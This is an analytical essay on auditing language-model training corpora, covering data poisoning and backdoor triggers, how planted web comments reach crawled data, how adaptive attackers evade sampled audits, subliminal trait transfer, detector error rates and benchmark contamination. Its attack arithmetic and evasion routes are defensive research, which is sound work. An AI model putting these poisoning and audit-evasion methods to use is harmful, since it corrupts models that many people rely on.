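Extra clean data can strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 planted examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a particular name appeared. The model never did so when trained on these alone, but when they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German 72 percent of the times the name appeared. The clean examples probably help the model learn that the name distinguishes the planted ones. The attack still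 needed a minimum number of planted examples.

Planted examples made up nearly 5 percent of that mixture, so a random sample of about 60 would probably include at least one. In the experiment, the same planted examples were harmless by themselves but effective in a data set 21 times as large, so it is risky to rely on dilution.

### How a web comment reaches a corpus

Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would reach the training data. They simulated comments on pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and processed them with the software and filters used for Dolma 3, without posting anything on real sites.

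| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15 percent. Most of the losses after the first step come from three filters in a row. The filter for basic quality rules lets through 29 percent of the pages that reach it, the English filter 40 percent, and the overall quality filter 47 percent.

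If a crawled page has a 0.13 percent chance of passing the filters, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 crawled pages to get 250 planted documents into the corpus. That is far more work than writing 250 documents, but the number of pages needed does not grow with the corpus, because each page's chance of passing stays the same if the developer crawls more of the web with the same filters.

The estimate depends on one crawler and one set of filters, and other developers may use different ones. It may also be too high, because some sites have defences against automated posting that do not show up in a saved page.

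Graf and colleagues then tested what planted comments do to a model. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor, and measured how often each model preferred that company. When planted text made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, this preference rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After instruction tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest.

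Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more likely to run the attacker's command after clean training. A general preference for a company may be easier to train away than a response to a specific trigger. The training methods also differed, so neither result shows whether larger models are safer after fine-tuning.

The figures from Graf and colleagues also offer a rough check of whether the amount of planted text matters more than its share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed share the larger models trained on more planted text. At a share of 0.001 percent, the preference before instruction tuning rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest.

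The difference is smaller between models trained on similar amounts of planted text. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, which made up 0.01 percent of its training data, and its preference rose by 9.5 points. A 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 planted tokens, at a tenth of that share, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. The results were further apart in another pair, where the preference rose by 16.0 points in a model trained on 600,000 planted tokens but by 11.2 in a larger one trained on 520,000.

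### If the adversary can see the sample

So far the attacker has had to act before the auditor draws the sample. That may change if a developer adds new crawls over time and audits them as they arrive, because an attacker might learn which documents the auditor has already drawn. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) study this situation as a game in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*. An adversary submits items one at a time, and the sampler decides at random whether to keep each one. The adversary sees each decision before choosing the next item.

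In their example, the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the adversary begins with 0.5. After each number, the adversary narrows the range to the part above it if the sampler kept it, or the part below if the sampler rejected it, and then submits the midpoint of the new range. Each new number is therefore larger than every number in the sample and smaller than every number the sampler has rejected. At the end, the sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers submitted, so its median is far from the median of all the numbers, even though every number had the same chance of being kept.

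This attack needs one more bit of precision for every item, so it is impractical for long streams. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that an adversary can do much less damage when the sample is only used to answer a limited set of questions. Their result covers reservoir sampling, which maintains a random sample of fixed size as items arrive. The sampler keeps the first n items, then admits the i-th item with probability n/i, replacing a random item in the sample.

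Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the shares of m kinds of document, each to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all the estimates are this close. Whatever the adversary does, a reservoir of

n = 2 × (ln m + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

documents is enough. For the 24 topics of Dolma 3, a margin of one percentage point and 95 percent confidence, this is about 137,000 documents, compared with 24,000 for a fixed corpus. For a million kinds it is 350,000. Neither figure depends on the size of the corpus.

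Some increase in sample size over a fixed corpus is unavoidable. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev construct a family of questions for which a small sample works on fixed data, but an adversary who reacts can defeat any reservoir smaller than about ln m divided by the logarithm of the stream's length. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) replaces ln m with the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on someone who must predict the answers one at a time, knowing only that some question in the family fits them all. This dimension can be small even when the family is infinite.

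*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) notes that the adversary in this game has full access to the sampler's internal state. Most real attackers would know less, so the guarantees are conservative.

These guarantees do not help with very rare documents, because the error ε has to be smaller than the share of the corpus those documents make up. For 250 documents in 15 billion, the formula gives a required sample size far larger than the corpus.

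A simpler argument works for planted documents. Suppose the auditor samples each arriving document with probability q, using a new random draw each time, and recognises every planted document in the sample. The adversary gets 250 planted documents past the auditor only if the auditor samples none of them. The probability of this is (1 − q)^250, whatever the adversary has seen, so a q of 1.19 percent still gives 95 percent confidence of catching at least one.

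Seeing the sample does help the adversary if the auditor stores it now and only later learns what to look for, because the attack that ends up in the corpus may be one that the sample missed. If there are m possible kinds of planted document, the probability that the corpus contains 250 of some kind and the sample contains none of that kind is at most m × (1 − q)^250. For a million kinds, the auditor has to store 6.5 percent of the corpus to keep this probability below 5 percent. It is safest to draw the sample only after the corpus is final. The owner can prove that the corpus was final by publishing a fingerprint of it, called a commitment, before the sample is drawn.

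### When planted documents share a source

Attackers can add text to some parts of a corpus more easily than others. Graf and colleagues found that comments can reach the training data but automatically placed advertisements do not, because the text that crawlers save doesn't include their content. An auditor who knows where each document came from can therefore stratify the sample by source and read a larger share of the documents from sources where outsiders can add text.

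Knowing which source contains the planted documents could greatly reduce the reading required. The table shows how many Dolma 3 documents an auditor must read to find at least one of 250 planted documents with 95 percent confidence if all 250 are in a known source. Wikipedia's share of the corpus comes from Graf and colleagues, and the calculation assumes that pages with comments are as common in the corpus as in the crawl.

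| Where the planted documents are | Size of the source | Documents to read | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in Dolma 3 | 3.87 billion | 46.1 million | 380 years |
| Pages with comments | 132 million | 1.6 million | 13 years |
| Wikipedia | 2.6 million | 31,000 | 3 months |

Dividing a corpus by language can help in the same way. Graf and colleagues warn that when a language has little available text, attackers may find it easier to supply a large part of it. The Czech part of HPLT 3.0 has 107 million documents, so an auditor concerned only about Czech would need to read about 1.3 million to find one of 250 planted documents. It is unknown whether 250 documents in one language are enough to create a backdoor in a multilingual model.

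Stratification barely reduces the number of documents an auditor must read when the auditor does not know which source to suspect. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents comes from a million websites with 1,000 pages each, and all 250 planted documents are on one of them. A quarter of that site's pages are planted, so 11 random pages from it are enough. But the auditor must read 11 pages from every site, or 11 million pages, which is only slightly fewer than the 11.9 million needed without stratification.

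An auditor who suspects one source but isn't sure can split the sample between that source and the rest of the corpus. Suppose the auditor can read a million documents from a corpus of a billion, and the suspected source contains 10 million. A uniform sample has a 22 percent chance of including at least one of 250 planted documents, wherever they are. If the auditor instead takes 200,000 documents from the suspected source and 800,000 from the rest, the chance rises to 99 percent if all the planted documents are in that source and falls only to 18 percent if none are.

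## Would the auditor recognise a bad document on reading it?

An auditor can miss a planted document even when the sample contains it. A detector's sensitivity, s, is the share of bad documents it flags, and its specificity, c, is the share of good documents it leaves unflagged. If c is even slightly below 1, the detector can flag thousands of good documents along with a few bad ones. Some training data also does harm that no reader could see in any single document.

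### Bad documents that the detector misses

If a share ε of the corpus is bad, a random document is both bad and flagged with probability εs. The sample size for a miss probability of δ therefore becomes

n = ln(1/δ) / (εs).

A detector that catches half of the bad documents doubles the reading. For k planted documents in a corpus of N, the chance of missing all of them is about

(1 − s × n/N)^k,

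so what counts is the sensitivity multiplied by the share of the corpus examined. Software that examines every document but recognises only 1.19 percent of the planted ones has the same 95 percent chance of catching one of 250 as an expert who recognises them all but reads 1.19 percent of the corpus. Where computing is cheap, even a poor detector may be worth running on the whole corpus.

Both formulas assume that the detector misses documents independently. Planted documents tend to be alike, so a detector that misses one may well miss them all. Suppose a detector always recognises nine kinds of attack and never recognises a tenth. If all ten kinds are equally likely, its average sensitivity is 90 percent. But it has at least a 10 percent chance of missing an attack however many documents it examines, so no sample size gives 95 percent confidence.

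An auditor can measure a reader's sensitivity by slipping known bad documents into the sample. If the reader catches all 29 of 29 such documents, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the reader's sensitivity is at least 90 percent. That figure holds only for bad documents like the ones in the test.

### Good documents that the detector flags

If p is the true prevalence, the share of documents that the detector flags is, on average,

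q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p).

The first term comes from bad documents and the second from good ones. Solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1),

which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99 percent flags 337 of 10,000 random documents. The raw share is 3.4 percent, and the corrected one is (0.0337 − 0.01)/0.79, or 3 percent.

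The correction works well when bad documents are common. The table shows what happens as they become rarer, for a detector that examines ten million documents, catches every bad one and has a specificity of 99.9 percent.

| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9,999 | 9% |
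| One in a million | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row, the number of false flags varies by about 100 from sample to sample, ten times the number of true flags. The corrected estimate can easily come out negative, and its margin of error is about 200 documents when the correct value is 10.

A small error in the assumed specificity distorts the estimate even more. If the true specificity is 99.89 percent, the detector produces 1,000 extra false flags, and the corrected estimate includes 1,000 bad documents that do not exist. The auditor would have to test the detector on about 3.8 billion documents known to be good, roughly the size of Dolma 3, to know the rate of false flags to within one in a million.

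False flags also make it impractical to reject a corpus as soon as its sample appears to contain anything bad. At a specificity of 99.9 percent, a sample of 3,000 documents from a clean corpus has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one flag. The auditor must therefore have someone check each flag before acting on it. In the last row of the table, this means reading 10,010 documents to find 10 bad ones. At a document a minute, that is about a month's work, far less than reading ten million documents would take.

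### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of images, videos and other items from the public web before using them to train its models. The scan flagged 1,098,047 as possible child sexual abuse material. Amazon removed them all and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States.

The scan compared fingerprints of the files with a database of known abuse material. Such fingerprints can also match files that are similar but not identical, and the operator sets a threshold for how similar they must be. "We intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold for scanning," an Amazon spokesperson said, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), and added that this produced a high percentage of false positives.

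For months hardly anyone outside the company knew this. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* recounts that NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The reporting form had a single box for "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for different reasons. The New York Times took the figures as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the Times article. In January 2026, Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports had included neither the file nor its fingerprint, and that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. Of the 1.5 million AI-related reports NCMEC counted in 2025, 1.1 million came from Amazon and contained "no actionable information".

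Senator Charles Grassley asked Amazon for an explanation in April 2026. Amazon (2026) replied that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the flagged items and found the other 1,093,671 (99.60 percent) to be false positives. It said it had retracted those reports and added more filters to the scan.

A small random sample would have exposed the problem at the start. From 1,000 random flags, reviewers would have confirmed four on average, and between one and eight in 96 percent of such samples. If they had confirmed exactly four, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of real cases would have been 0.1 to 1 percent, or about 1,200 to 11,200 of all the flagged items. At a minute per flag, the review would have taken 17 hours. Even 100 flags would probably have been enough. If reviewers had found no real case among them, they could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that at least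 97 percent of all the flags were false.

The sample works so well here because it is used to check the flags, where false positives are common, rather than the whole corpus, where real cases are extremely rare. If Amazon scanned two billion items, about 2 in a million were confirmed cases, and an auditor would have needed 1.4 million random items for a 95 percent chance of including one.

On the same assumption, the scan wrongly flagged only about one harmless item in 1,800, a specificity of 99.945 percent, but nearly all its flags were still wrong. These errors hardly mattered for cleaning the corpus, since Amazon lost about 0.05 percent of its material. The threshold was a poor choice only for reports that investigators would have to read.

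Reviewing the scan's flags cannot reveal what it missed. The scan looked for known material, so a new image would generally not have matched anything in the database. Amazon's figures do not include an estimate of the scan's sensitivity.

### How far reviewers agree

Sensitivity and specificity can be defined only if every document has a correct label. Amazon's reviewers could presumably agree on most of the images, but "harmful" is a much vaguer category for text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) asked two specialists to label 491 web pages. The specialists separated pages that promote harm, which the researchers call toxic, from pages that only discuss it, such as news reports or health advice. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

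Agreement was weaker in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), a study of the filters that developers apply to training data. Two linguistics students decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They gave the same answer 85 percent of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. That kappa implies that two people answering at random, each saying "remove" as often as these two did, would have agreed on 72 percent of the sentences. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automatic filters disagreed, so agreement on ordinary text is probably better.

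Mendu and colleagues also wrote labelling instructions for a language model, refined them on GPT-4o, and compared the resulting labels with the specialists'. They then gave the same instructions to other models and tested Perspective API, an older toxicity filter.

| Detector | Toxic pages flagged (sensitivity) | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 87% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 55% | 76% |
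| Perspective API | 51% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 23% | 71% |
| DeepSeek R1, 32B version | 3% | 50% |

The formula above implies that an auditor using the last detector would need a sample 26 times as large as with GPT-4o. The gap is weak evidence of how capable the models are, because the researchers had tuned the wording of the instructions for GPT-4o. Newer models would probably do better, but an auditor still has to measure the sensitivity of each combination of model and instructions. Sensitivity also varies by subject. GPT-4o found 87 percent of the toxic sexual pages but only 57 percent of those spreading disinformation or extremist ideology.

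The figures in the last column of the table would be worse on a real corpus, because toxic pages are rarer there. At least a third of the test pages were toxic, assuming few fell into more than one category, whereas the researchers estimate the toxic share of three large web corpora at 2.1 to 4.1 percent. At those shares, wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless pages would produce about one false flag for every two to four toxic pages.

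To label text faster, the team trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's answers. HarmFormer flagged 81 percent of the toxic pages in its test set, but GPT-4o had also labelled that set. Any page GPT-4o wrongly called harmless counted as harmless in the test, so the figure does not show how well HarmFormer agrees with people.

### Traits that pass through harmless text

Better reviewers would not help if there is nothing in the documents to see. In 2025 Cloud and co-authors described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write data such as sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a "student", a second copy of the same model, on what was left. Students trained on the numbers chose owls as their favourite animal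 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers trained to behave badly in many ways passed that on too.

Cloud and co-authors also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the student and teacher started with the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

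Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from one model to another. They had a dolphin-loving version of GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes, and used a second model to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student trained on the remaining paraphrases named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases by a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the effect was 18 points. The effect was weaker for other animals, at 11 points for eagles and 2 to 4 for elephants, wolves and owls, and the result for owls could have been chance.

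Backdoors can pass from teacher to student the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained student models on number sequences the teacher had generated, which contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with a female name and on none of the others.

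An auditor would see only part of what those students learned from, because a corpus contains only text and the students also received the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. A student that learned from the text alone needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17 percent before falling to 8.5 percent.

### How robust is the effect?

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning would happen outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50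 percent of its answers when the prompt was the same as in training, but in 13 percent when the prompt was empty.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all of a model's parameters. Their model had only 160 million parameters, while Nief and colleagues mainly used models with 4 and 7 billion, so both results may be right.

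Tang and colleagues also found transfer between different models, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models started from different parameters and were trained on their data in different orders, only 19 percent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer when they tried to pass letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model.

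All these experiments involved fine-tuning a finished model on data written by a single teacher. A pretraining corpus mixes text from many sources. A growing share of that text is synthetic, but nobody has shown that a trait survives when one teacher's output is diluted in this way. The risk is probably highest for developers who train a model on large amounts of text from an earlier version of it.

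If the teacher's documents look exactly like harmless ones, the auditor's detector flags both at the same rate, so its sensitivity, s, equals 1 − c, where c is its specificity. The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, s + c − 1, is then zero, and the flags contain no information about prevalence, however large the sample.

A detector that does only slightly better than chance can still be useful if enough of the data is affected. Suppose it flags 5 percent of harmless documents and 6 percent of the teacher's. It would be useless for judging any one document, but 10,000 of the teacher's documents would produce about 600 flags, more than four standard deviations above the 500 expected from harmless ones. The auditor would need to run the detector on a comparable collection known to be clean to learn that 500 is normal.

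There is some evidence that such statistical traces exist. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the 160-million-parameter models, the random sequences passed on 40 to 92 percent of the preference. In one-billion-parameter models from another family, they passed on only 5 to 36 percent, so frequencies don't fully explain the effect.

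### Can backdoor data be told from ordinary data?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) offers an older argument that even visible poisoning may have no clear boundary. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Every altered picture still showed a cat, so the unchanged labels were still right. Models trained on the result tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat.

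An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on unmodified ImageNet classify the whole picture as a tennis ball, which is a backdoor by most definitions even though nobody planted it.

A detection program receives only the data. The same collection of cats in hats could come from an attacker or from people who like to photograph cats in hats, and the program must give the same verdict in both cases. It can be right in both only if it assumes something about what natural data or attacks look like. Khaddaj and colleagues went through the existing defences and found such an assumption in each:

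| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can make them blend in |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The hat does not fit |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean data | Correctly labelled poisoned examples may help |
| The model can do without features that occur in only a few examples | Real models need many rare features |

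They proposed their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is the average change in the model's output on examples with that feature when one more such example is added to the training set. If some natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, and a defence has no basis for singling out the trigger. They illustrated the measure on a small set of images by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data, but their detection method uses an approximation that takes less computation.

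The argument rules out a detector that works without assumptions, but an auditor of text can usually make some. People do not normally break off an article to write gibberish, so a careful reader would probably notice the documents used in the simplest pretraining attacks. The argument matters more for a backdoor made of plausible text. There it may be better to ask what the data makes a model do, whoever wrote it, because a tennis ball that fools the model is a problem even if nobody planted it. An auditor may not be able to tell this by reading either. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoned text can teach a language model a response that appears nowhere in its training data.

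### Testing what the data does to a model

Defences that only inspect or rewrite the data have a mixed record. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data, and the poison survived all 11 such defences they tried, although audits of the trained model sometimes caught it. The effect depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. When an attack needs a sizeable share, the only obstacle for an auditor who samples is recognising the poisoned examples.

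Some newer methods detect bad documents by measuring how a model reacts to the text. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports that base models, which have not been trained as assistants, can pick up hidden objectives in text that ordinary classifiers miss. In a real audit, someone would have to decide which scores count as suspicious without knowing whether any given document was bad. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) examines gradients, the changes that a piece of data would make to a model's parameters in training. For data from a teacher model with an artificially induced trait, the gradients correlated with the direction the researchers had used to induce it.

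Other methods examine the student after training. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a detector for traits tied to particular words. In tests, it scored a randomly chosen bad case higher than a good one more than 99 percent of the time. Traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors, can be stored elsewhere in the model, and the paper lists these as a remaining risk.

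Most defences against subliminal learning require knowing which trait to look for. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) present one that doesn't. They take several data sets that one teacher wrote for different tasks and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each. The skills required differ between data sets, but a trait that the teacher puts into all of them should shift every copy's parameters in much the same direction.

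The method multiplies the average parameter change by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions where the change varies more between copies. Egan and colleagues define a direction's inconsistency as the variance of the change along it divided by the square of the average change. They prove that if the trait's inconsistency is at most a tenth of any shared skill's, only about 1 percent of the resulting direction's squared length lies outside the trait's direction, apart from small error terms.

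The auditor can then exaggerate the change in that direction to see its effect. In tests with animal preferences on a model of 7 billion parameters, this made the model mention the animal in answers about other subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

The method returns a direction whether or not there is a trait, so Egan and colleagues call it a screening procedure that does not certify anything. It also needs several data sets known to come from the same teacher, but web text is not labelled with the model that wrote it. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of synthetic data and testing that model directly, which an auditor can do only if the developer kept those records.

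## Can a sample show that test questions leaked into the corpus?

A corpus is contaminated when it contains questions from a benchmark, a fixed set that developers use to test and compare models. The auditor has the whole benchmark, so one copy of a leaked question in the sample is enough to reveal the leak. Finding a duplicate within the corpus is harder because the sample must contain both copies.

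### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose a question occurs in c separate documents and the auditor samples a share p of the corpus. Each copy stays outside the sample with probability 1 − p, so the sample catches the question with probability

1 − (1 − p)^c.

| Copies in the corpus (c) | 0.1% sample | 1% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | more than 99.9% |

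The odds of detecting a leak are much better for a benchmark as a whole. If 1,000 questions have each leaked once, in separate documents, a 1 percent sample contains ten of them on average. Of all such samples, 96 percent contain between 5 and 17, and only about one in 23,000 contains none. One confirmed hit proves a leak, and dividing the number of hits by the sampling rate p estimates its size. Ten hits give an estimate of 1,000 leaked copies, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 480 to 1,840.

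That is an estimate of how many copies leaked, but it is harder to determine how many different questions they include. If only 100 questions had leaked, ten times each, the sample would also contain ten hits on average. In about two out of three samples with ten hits, all ten would be different questions, as they would be if every question in the benchmark had leaked once.

Not finding a particular question in a sample is almost no evidence that it didn't leak. An auditor who thought there was a 50 percent chance the question had leaked once should lower that to 49.7 percent after not finding it in a 1 percent sample. Even if the sample contains no benchmark questions, the rule of three allows for almost 300 leaked copies, or 30 percent of the benchmark.

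Someone who read 10,000 random documents from Dolma 3 would have about a 1 in 390 chance of finding any of the 1,000 leaked questions, so software has to compare the test questions with the corpus.

### Leaks that arrive together

The calculation assumes that each question is in a separate document. If someone posted the entire benchmark on one page, a 1 percent sample would have a 1 percent chance of containing all 1,000 questions and a 99 percent chance of containing none. With 100 questions on each of ten pages, the chance of finding any is 9.6 percent. The chance of detecting a leak depends on the number of documents that contain leaked questions. A similar problem arises when planted documents are all in one shard.

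Real leaks can be very uneven. infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* tracks the share of benchmark questions that appear in successive Common Crawl archives. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share was 0.7 percent in April 2025, 74.2 percent in May and 7.3 percent in June. For MGSM, a multilingual benchmark made from GSM8K problems, it went from 0.8 to 72.8 to 6.0 percent over the same months. A few pages that only the May crawl visited could explain these jumps. If so, a 1 percent sample of the May crawl could easily have missed nearly the whole leak, and a sample of the April crawl would have given no warning of it.

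### Looking for questions in disguise

A leaked question may also be reworded, translated or turned into a slightly different exercise. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, and they call contamination by such examples "soft". For instance, one question in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The Olmo 3 training data contains a function that does this in different code, with hardly any wording in common.

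The researchers took a random 1 percent of the pretraining data, sampled from each source in proportion to its size, along with all the data used to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. They converted these 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings, which took two days on eight H100 processors, and compared each passage with each benchmark question. For MBPP and for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, a language model then judged passages from the 0.1 percent most similar to each question. A stronger model rechecked the pairs the first one flagged.

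| Benchmark | What the search found |
|---|---|
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates of every question |
| CodeForces | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of questions |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of questions, few semantic duplicates |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | None |

The ZebraLogic copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The researchers had searched all of that data. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score without knowing about the copies, and has since corrected the mistake.

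Pairs wrongly judged to be duplicates could have inflated the CodeForces result. When the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand, they found that the first judge had accepted up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates. A question counts as contaminated if any of its 100 closest passages is judged a duplicate. If 1.4 percent of pairs were wrongly accepted, independently of one another, 76 percent of questions would appear contaminated even if there were no duplicates. However, the recheck must have removed some errors, and the share of pairs judged to be duplicates was near zero among the less similar passages, which suggests that the judge was not accepting pairs at random.

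Counting only the closest passage leaves much less room for such errors. By that measure, 28 percent of CodeForces questions and 90 percent of MBPP questions have a duplicate, so the MBPP finding is reliable. The true figure for CodeForces could be well below 76 percent. It could also be higher, because the judge missed 30 percent of the training examples that matched only part of a problem.

### Do disguised questions raise scores?

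To find out whether such duplicates affect accuracy, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half. The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy in percent, first on that half and then on the other. Ranges cover several ways of rewriting the questions.

| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies | After rewritten versions |
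|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66 | 88 and 87 | 86–88 and 86–88 |
| ZebraLogic | 37 | 48 and 43 | 28–39 and 28–37 |
| MBPP | 46 | 63 and 49 | 55 and 54 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the model had learned something about that kind of question beyond the answers it was trained on. Training on passages similar to MuSR questions made almost no difference. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles did not help, and one combination of changes made the model worse. The 7-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

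The researchers call a gain shallow if it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones. The MuSR gain fits this description, though the evidence is weak because the model scored little better than guessing on the related test. The MBPP gain doesn't fit, because training on rewritten MBPP questions also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55 to 67 percent. The training examples also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the MuSR gain may come from training on a stronger model's reasoning about murder mysteries.

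A further experiment used an amount of contamination meant to be realistic. The researchers mixed four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR questions into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained without the rewritten questions. For Olmo 3, about half of that difference arose because the model trained without them got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

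### How far the 1 percent sample reaches

Some of these findings also hold for the full corpus. A question with a duplicate in the sample has one in the corpus, so if the judge is right, searching more of the corpus cannot lower the share of contaminated questions. The size of any increase is unknown, for the same reason that it is hard to count the websites a sample has missed.

The complete search of the later training data shows that it contained no MuSR duplicates that the method could detect. But the pretraining data was only sampled, and finding no duplicates in the sample is compatible with almost 300 in the rest of the corpus, more than one for each of the 250 mysteries, and with far more if they are concentrated in a few documents. The paper therefore overstates its evidence when it says in passing that the Olmo 3 corpus contains none. This does not invalidate the fine-tuning comparison,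 because the clean and contaminated models started from the same pretrained model.

The dose of four duplicates per 10,000 examples is a shakier extrapolation. It comes from MBPP, where the judge accepted 40 percent of the 0.1 percent most similar passages as duplicates. MBPP's cleaned test set has 257 questions. If that rate held for each question throughout the corpus, and each duplicate matched only one question, a tenth of all training examples would be MBPP duplicates, which is hard to believe when the corpus is mostly web pages. Probably either many examples match several questions, or the rate is typical only of collections rich in code. The researchers observed a rate of zero for MuSR, so the experiment shows what such a dose would do, not what happened to Olmo 3.

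Spiesberger and colleagues did not have the budget to embed the whole corpus. At the speed they reached, the eight processors they used would take about 200 days to do so, which a large developer could afford.

### Searching the whole corpus for exact text

Finding exact copies in a whole corpus takes much less computing. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, then calculate the number of occurrences from the distance between them. Counting a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

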